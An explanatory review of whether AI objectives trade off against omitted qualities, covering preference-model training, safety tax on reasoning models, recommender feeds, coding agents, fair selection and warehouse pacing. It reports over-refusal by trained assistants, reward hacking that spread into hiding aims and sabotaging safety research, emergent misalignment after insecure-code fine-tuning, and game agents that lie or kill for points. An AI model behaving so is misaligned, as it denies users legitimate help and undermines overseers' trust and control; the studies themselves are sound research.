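Bai and colleagues used both kinds of weighting. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness, where people chose the better answer to an ordinary request, and for harmlessness, where people tried to provoke harmful answers. They trained preference models of several sizes on mixtures of the two, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 per cent. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so adding comparisons of one kind meant removing the same number of the other.

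Preference models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind. A shortage of harmlessness data could explain accuracy near chance, but accuracy far below chance means the model has learned to prefer harmful answers. If its training data always favours the more informative answer, it will give a high score to clear instructions for robbing a bank. Mixing the two kinds of data matters mainly because each corrects a mistake the model would learn from the other alone.

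Larger models were less sensitive to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in training. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. The difference is some evidence that capacity was scarce in the smallest models, since learning when to help and when to refuse takes more capacity than learning to treat every request the same way.

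At an earlier stage of the same project, many of the assistants trained with reinforcement learning gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and earns nearly the highest harmlessness score, so training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness could still improve. Using more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model rewarded only for harmlessness refused most prompts and had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score of the models compared.

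Most requests have an answer that is both helpful and safe, so an assistant can be harmless without refusing everything. The two goals still conflict for requests such as the bank robbery, where the user wants exactly the information that would do harm. More parameters or longer answers would not remove this conflict. Even for these requests, Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain the problem and perhaps dissuade the user, but the assistant could not learn this from their data because people had labelled only the more harmful of two answers.

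In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the conflict inside reward models. They trained 54 models from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on Anthropic's data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. Nearly half of the neurons associated with either objective were associated with both, although these shared neurons made up less than 5 per cent of all neurons. Copying the shared neurons' activity from a helpfulness model into a mixed model moved the mixed model's scores in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness model moved them in the other.

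Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons. The experiment supports the claim that the objectives conflict in those neurons, but it doesn't show that neurons are scarce, because more than 95 per cent of them were not shared. Training may reuse a few neurons because both objectives depend on first assessing the same feature of an answer, such as how fully it complies with a request. Results from Bai and colleagues suggest that the conflict would matter less in a much larger model.

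Their measure of what mixed training loses is also hard to interpret. They report that, on helpfulness tasks, mixed models retained only 57 per cent of the correct judgements that at least one specialised model had made. But to retain them all, a single model would have to match the right specialised model every time two of them disagreed, since one of the two is always right. On one set of deliberately misleading pairs, the harmlessness models were right 74 per cent of the time, the helpfulness models 23 per cent and the mixed models 21 per cent. Harmlessness training had improved a form of helpfulness it did not measure, perhaps by making the models less inclined to favour attractive answers. The mixed models performed much like the helpfulness models and lost that benefit.

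### The cost to other abilities

Alignment training meant to improve conversation can also affect other abilities. Askell, Bai and colleagues found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues later tested whether the same was true of full RLHF. Before and after training, they gave models seven standard tests, including tests of general knowledge and common sense. When the prompt contained no worked examples, small models did worse after training, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better.

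RLHF also lowered the programming scores of small coding models and modestly raised those of large ones, even though the people giving feedback had no instructions to test programming. Adding summarisation data to the preference models' training did not worsen their performance on summarisation or on helpfulness and harmlessness. These results are strong evidence against a general rule that alignment training reduces ability. Size may not fully explain why small and large models differed, because the feedback came from conversations with models of 52 billion parameters, so the largest models learned from text much like their own.

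Other studies found losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the most effective remedy in that study, but a slight loss remained.

Comparisons across finished models give different results again. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each of 26 chat models' scores on ordinary tests into a single capability score, then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks, where higher means safer. The table gives the rank correlations.

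| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The high correlations also show that some desirable qualities usually improve without separate effort. But the correlations are across different models, which vary in size, data and training, so they cannot show what would happen if one developer trained one model harder on one quality.

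The negative correlations are poor evidence of scarcity too. The more capable models generally had more computation, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain why they were more sycophantic. People often like to hear that they are right, and a more capable model may be better at telling them so. Canale's survey also lists a remedy that uses synthetic training data and needs few resources, which would be surprising if making models more honest meant sacrificing something valuable.

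In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale measured how the computation needed to correct a model changes with its size. For risky stated dispositions, it grew as model size to the power 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. For false answers, the exponent was −0.05, so the computation needed hardly changed. A budget that grows with model size would therefore cover these corrections more easily in larger models, although the exponents rose towards 1 at the largest sizes. The result for sycophancy was undetermined, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

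### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, revived the case for a trade-off. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed one 32-billion-parameter model through two stages of training. The first stage taught an ordinary chat model to reason, and the second taught it to refuse harmful requests. For the second stage, they compared two sets of 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about safety. They measured reasoning by the average score on three tests in mathematics and science.

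| Stage | Reasoning score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Each training stage improved the quality it targeted but harmed the other. Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Safety training on DirectRefusal then reduced reasoning ability by more than the first stage had raised it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when one stage follows the other.

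One of their results counts against a frontier. They also applied SafeChain to LIMO32B, a reasoning model built from the same chat model. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Because the model lost accuracy without becoming safer, it moved further inside the frontier rather than along it.

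In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss occurs because safety examples, usually written by another model or a person, also teach the model an unfamiliar way of thinking. They had the model put the examples into its own words before it trained on them, and kept the original wherever the new version failed a quality check. The 7-billion-parameter model started with a reasoning score of 57.8 and a safety score of 38.3.

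| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With R1-ACT, rewording doubled the reasoning score without reducing safety, so the original training had left a lot of room to improve reasoning without making the model less safe. With DirectRefusal, rewording recovered 30 points of reasoning but lowered safety by 3 points. In a model with 32 billion parameters, reasoning similarly rose from 47.0 to 60.1, while safety fell from 97.0 to 93.9. In all these runs, reasoning still ended below its starting level.

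In another version of the experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters on the reworded DirectRefusal examples instead of adjusting every parameter. Reasoning rose to 59.2 and safety to 98.7, both above their starting scores. If reasoning and safety had been competing for limited parameters, training fewer of them should have made the conflict worse. The result needs repeating, since the same method with the original wording left the safety scores exactly where they started, as if the training had had no effect.

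Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning got worse as the model's answers to mathematics problems moved away from its original ones. This fits the idea of a limited distance, but changes of style wasted part of that distance. The size of the effect is uncertain because two conditions that both used 600 examples in the original wording gave accuracies of 16.4 and 29.0 per cent. The measurements may be noisy, or the set-ups may have differed.

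Data and training steps were not scarce either. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, compared with 99.5 for 1,000 examples. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. Reasoning training had therefore probably suppressed the model's tendency to refuse without erasing what it knew about harm.

Those ten examples still did damage that the reasoning tests don't measure. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines the cost of safety as lost usefulness on harmless requests. On a test of harmless questions that can look dangerous, Xie and colleagues' starting model never refused unnecessarily. It avoided unnecessary refusals only 52 per cent of the time after ten DirectRefusal examples, and 50 per cent after 1,000. With R1-ACT, the figure was 44 per cent after ten examples, all about harmful requests,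 but 81 per cent after 959 examples that included harmless ones. The longer R1-ACT training did less harm because it taught the model when to refuse. If safety and usefulness drew on a shared budget, the longer training should have done more harm.

Several other studies suggest that there is slack, meaning that a model can gain one quality with little or no loss of another. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning degraded reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data about AI behaviour to the pretraining mix and finds better alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and ranks three reasoning models as the safest, so good reasoning and safety can coexist. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),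 a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. The evidence on open models supports this recommendation, though most of it comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Lessons that spread

A change in one behaviour can also spread to behaviours that share no obvious input with it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to programming. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind.

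The broad misconduct did not come from insecure code crowding out good advice. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant's code and the amount of training were the same. The difference is probably in what the examples taught the model about the assistant's character. An assistant that secretly endangers its users might also harm them in other ways, while helping a teacher suggests no such tendency.

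Anthropic reported a similar effect in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers described ways to cheat on programming tasks to a model, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users, hide its aims and sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

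Both experiments come close to a direct test of the budget explanation, because they keep the rewarded behaviour nearly constant and change its meaning. Whether the spillover helps or harms depends on what the model learns, so a designer can't predict it by counting parameters or training steps. Good habits could spread in the same way, as suspicion of misleading answers may have done in Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models.

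Attributes can also change together without further training. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to score points in ten text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. They then steered the trained agents by combining each agent's preferences with a classifier that predicted which actions involved, for example, killing or deception. The table shows the trade-off, with ethical violations scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100. The artificial conscience is an earlier method that penalises harmful actions during training.

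| Agent | Share of available points (%) | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered, half weight on the classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, full weight on the classifier | 11.9 | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues describe a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour but, judging by their table, most of the misconduct added very little to the agent's score. The artificial conscience removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and lowered the score by 2 percentage points. Steering with half weight removed only slightly more violations but lowered the score by 14 points.

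Steering an agent away from killing, physical harm, stealing or power-seeking tended to reduce the other three as well, but it tended to increase deception and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues think this happens because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a violent one. For example, an agent that may not kill a guard lies to him instead, however much time or computing power it has. If the game also let the agent walk around the guard, it could avoid killing him without lying.

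## Which deployed AI systems have a fixed budget to divide?

Researchers choose the budget when they train a model or design a game, but a deployed system's limits depend on where it is used, such as the size of a screen or the number of people who can check its output. We compare four kinds of deployed system: feeds that rank posts, agents that write code, algorithms that select people for limited places, and systems that control buildings and warehouses. Each has a scarce input, but the proxy attribute and the omitted attributes don't always compete for it.

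### Recommender feeds

A social media feed can fit only a few posts on each screen, and its users have limited time each day, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stylised recommender. The proxy attribute is engagement, such as clicking, replying and watching. The omitted attributes include the quality of posts, whether users want to see them, and how users feel about people with different political views.

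In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of filling the first ten places in a Twitter feed. In February 2023, 806 users rated the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary).

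| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |

Ranking by engagement gave users slightly more of what they said they wanted overall than a chronological feed did, but less of it in politics. A chronological feed doesn't select for engagement or users' wishes, so it is probably far from the best achievable combination of the two, and a ranking can improve both.

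Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each user from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Making room for one omitted attribute reduced another, exposure to opposing views. The pool was small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the user's opponents. The survey also can't show how much engagement the platform would lose.

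Some of the conflict may come from the kind of engagement a platform rewards. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with those expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts (−0.15).

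Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, perhaps because people reply to posts they disagree with. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If replies are the cause of the conflict, X could reduce it by changing that weight, without making room for more posts on the screen. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this causally, and their records of users' own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

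### How long the platform measures

The conflict between engagement and quality also depends on how long the platform waits before measuring engagement. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. Most thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a product change rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. One exception they named was a change to quality signals, which are scores for features such as clickbait.

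| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from a random group's ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

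Suppose a feed full of clickbait holds each user for 31 minutes a day and a better feed holds them for 30, but 5 per cent of the clickbait feed's users leave each month and only 3 per cent of the better feed's. Clickbait is ahead in the first month, but by the sixth, departures have reduced its average to 24.0 minutes a day per original user, against 25.8 for the better feed. Quality and engagement therefore compete for places in the feed if the platform judges it after two weeks, but not if the platform judges it after six months.

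Sigerson and colleagues add that published work probably overstates how common such reversals are, because reversals make interesting reading. A longer horizon also helps only the kinds of quality that bring users back. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, an account of an earlier workshop, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that many types of quality signal increase long-term retention. But they found that ranking changes seldom affect well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A platform that waited a year to measure retention would still have little reason to protect well-being or limit polarisation.

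Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured polarisation directly in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, they used a browser extension to show 9,386 people either their ordinary Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted or added posts such as constructive comments and reliable news.

An index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations under the five alternative rankings. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase on X implies that its own ranking wasn't already keeping users active for as long as possible. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where doing better for either business or society means doing worse for the other.

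Users also reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly in the group with added news and the group whose feeds included posts that challenged political stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 without significantly worsening users' experience. All these effects are small, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers. The extra minutes on X must also have replaced other activities, so slack for the platform doesn't necessarily mean that its users had time to spare.

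Feeds therefore have a fixed budget of places, and posts compete for it. Engagement and quality compete less than posts do. They conflict most clearly in political content and over short periods. At least one large platform seems to have been able to improve both engagement and an omitted attribute.

### Coding agents

A coding agent writes and tests changes to software with little supervision. Its proxy attribute is usually the number of automated tests its code passes. An important omitted attribute is maintainability, meaning how easily other programmers can understand and change the code later.

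METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared test results with human judgement in its *Research Update* (2025). It manually checked whether a software project could adopt an agent's code without substantial extra work. On 18 real tasks from two large projects, agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of gaps in its tests, poor formatting or low general quality. The researchers had spent a few hours refining the agents' instructions, mostly on testing and on how to submit their work.

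In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. According to a summary on daily.dev, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to unrelated code, but also failures in core functionality that the tests had missed.

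These results show that tests leave out a lot, but not that passing them uses up a resource needed for maintainability. An agent may need hardly any more computation to write clear code than muddled code. To show competition, METR would have to find that agents could improve the rejected changes only by passing fewer tests.

Human attention is a more plausible bottleneck. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the product. The table compares the period before the target with the end of the study in April 2026.

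| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, so the budget for computation was not fixed. Reviewing was much harder to expand. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

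The figures are consistent with a nearly fixed supply of careful attention. Of every 100 pull requests before the target, 39 received a written comment from a human. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and 21 per cent of them, about 65, received one. The number with comments grew 1.7-fold, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The rest of the growth was in pull requests that reviewers approved without comment or never reviewed. For every 11 unreviewed pull requests before the target, there were about 99 by the end.

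Any harm to the software itself is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow an AI-written change. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures do not cover maintainability. They cite earlier research in which AI tools increased the long-term complexity of code, and a controlled experiment that found no penalty when later developers worked on code written with AI.

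Automated review may have replaced some of the lost human attention. It has relieved the shortage if AI reviewers find the same problems that people did, but if they catch bugs and miss confusing designs, maintainability may decline for years before anyone notices. StrongDM, a software company, has gone further than the company in this study. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This rule ends the competition for reviewers' time, but maintainability then depends entirely on what the automated checks measure.

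Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how much attention each AI-written change needs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, although AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. The study covers a single company with unusually generous conditions, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

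Nobody has shown that passing tests and maintainability compete for a coding agent's own effort. But reviewing more code competes with reviewing it carefully for human reviewers' time, and at this company the amount of review per change fell sharply. The effect of that drop on maintainability is still unknown.

### People and limited places

A hospital programme has only 100 places, so admitting one patient means excluding another. The patients compete for places, but the attributes the programme is meant to serve can still rise together if it has been admitting the wrong patients.

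The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* that it predicted patients' future medical costs and used them to measure need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Predicted cost was the proxy attribute, and health need and equal treatment were the omitted attributes.

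Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions of the algorithm to predict different things and compared the patients each version scored highest. The number of places was the same each time.

| What the algorithm predicted | Selected patients' share of all costs | Selected patients' share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
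| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

With the same number of places, the second version selected patients with about 40 per cent more chronic illness and nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It did worse only at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme is meant to save money but not if cost was just a stand-in for illness.

Replacing a proxy is easier than balancing two things that people really want. In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programmes with limited resources in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the selection to reach a more similar share of the people in need in each group. This improved fairness substantially with almost no loss of accuracy.

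*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examined pretrial detention decisions in Broward County, Florida. It estimated that detaining equal shares of each racial group, while keeping the total number of detainees the same, would lead defendants awaiting trial to commit about 9 per cent more violent crime.

The size of the adjustment may explain part of the difference. Suppose a programme admits everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of benefiting. In one group, the lowest-ranked people it admits have chances of 50, 51 and 52 per cent, and so on upwards. In another group, the highest-ranked people it rejects have chances of 49, 48 and 47 per cent, and so on downwards. Moving one place from the first group to the second loses a hundredth of an expected success. Moving ten places loses one expected success, a hundred times as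 much, because each further move exchanges two people whose chances are further apart. A modest correction can therefore lose very few expected successes even when a complete one would lose many.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods close the gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off, sometimes without helping the other. This could go unnoticed if the accuracy score doesn't change. When the number of places is fixed, moving one from a person in one group to a person in another at least helps the person who gains it, but the person who loses it is still worse off.

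The people being ranked may also have a budget to divide. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants, such as job applicants, who split their effort between creative work, which depends on expertise, and mechanical work, which AI makes more productive. In the model, once AI is capable enough, contestants put all their effort into mechanical work, and the results no longer show who has expertise. In nearly 1,500 scripts from machine learning contests on Kaggle, stronger contestants put in about 50 per cent more creative effort than weaker ones but no more mechanical effort. These contests took place before ChatGPT, so the data can't test the model's main prediction. The paper recommends assessments that depend mostly on creative work, which would bring the omitted attribute into the score.

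Selection for limited places therefore has the most rigid budget of the four settings, but we can infer little from this about whether attributes conflict. A programme with a poor proxy can often serve both need and fairness better without adding places. Serious trade-offs are more likely when the proxy is good and a rule requires large departures from the proxy's ranking.

### Buildings and warehouses

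A building's controller uses energy to keep people comfortable, but a better controller can save energy without making them less comfortable. Chen, Cai and Bergés (2019) tested a learning controller called Gnu-RL in a real conference room for three weeks. It used 16.7 per cent less cooling than the existing controller and also kept the room closer to the chosen temperature.

Energy use and comfort could both improve because the old controller was wasteful. Cooling a room below the temperature its users want uses more energy and makes them less comfortable. But Gnu-RL's objective counted departures from the chosen temperature as well as energy, so comfort was not an omitted attribute. A controller rewarded only for saving energy could have switched the cooling off. The trial also covered only one room for a short time. Once the waste is gone, saving more energy on a very hot day means letting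 the room get warmer.

In a warehouse, the scarce input is time for workers' bodies to recover between movements. The proxy attribute is items handled per hour, and safety is an omitted attribute if the software that sets the pace doesn't count injuries. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (US Senate committee staff, 2024) describes an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, which found that the risk of injury fell when the company temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed their speed targets. Amazon says that the analysis was flawed and that later work did not support its conclusion.

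Robots change the kind of work as well as its pace. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but about 77 per cent more of the less severe ones. A plausible explanation is that robots take over walking and heavy lifting but bring items to workers faster, so workers repeat the same movements more often.

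The building was run inefficiently, so a better controller could improve both energy use and comfort. In the warehouse, working faster leaves less time for recovery unless the technique changes. Robots reduced severe injuries but probably increased less severe ones, so a company that tracked only severe injuries would miss part of the harm.

### A test for a particular system

Most of this evidence comes from changes that companies made for other reasons. A team with its own system could learn more by running three experiments and tracking several held-out attributes, which it measures but leaves out of the system's objective.

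In the first experiment, the team varies the proxy's weight and keeps the budget fixed. In the second, it varies the budget and keeps the weight fixed. In the third, it keeps both fixed and gives the system a new tool or action.

| Experiment | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on the proxy | Proxy and held-out attribute both rise | Slack or joint production |
| More weight on the proxy | Proxy rises, held-out attribute falls | Conflict over this range, cause unknown |
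| More weight on the proxy | Held-out attribute falls, proxy does not rise | Damage that gains nothing |
| Bigger budget | Loss in the held-out attribute shrinks | Competition for a scarce input |
| Bigger budget | Loss grows along with output | By-product harm |
| New tool | Both rise | The old technique was limiting both |
| New tool | Proxy rises, held-out attribute falls | The tool has replaced a method that produced both, or raises the score in a harmful way |

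If a bigger budget doesn't change the loss, competition could still be the cause, because a system that gives the held-out attribute no weight may spend the whole increase on the proxy. The team can check by keeping the proxy at its old level and having the system spend the rest of the budget on the held-out attribute. If the attribute improves, the two were competing for the budget. If it can't improve at any budget, the two probably depend on the same setting, like two people who share a thermostat.

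For a coding agent, the team should vary computation and human review time separately, because a company can buy more computation much more easily than more review time. One version might have four times the computation, and another might have 40 minutes of human review for each change instead of ten. The held-out attributes could include maintainers' judgements of the code, made without knowing which version wrote it, and the time another programmer needs to alter it six months later. The team should not use these measures to decide which version to launch, because selecting on them would make them part of the proxy.

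Experiments need to last long enough for people to respond. According to Sigerson and colleagues, most experiments in the industry run for two weeks or less, but a change in social media ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Facebook's test without quality signals looked like a success after a month. A team can't delay every launch for two years, but it can keep a small random group on the old version and continue comparing it with the new one.

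The versions must not share the scarce input, such as reviewers' attention, during the test. If one agent wrote twice as many changes as another and the same reviewers checked both agents' work, the first agent's changes would take attention away from the second's. The code from both would get worse, and the comparison would show little difference. Assigning each version to a separate team with its own reviewers would avoid this.
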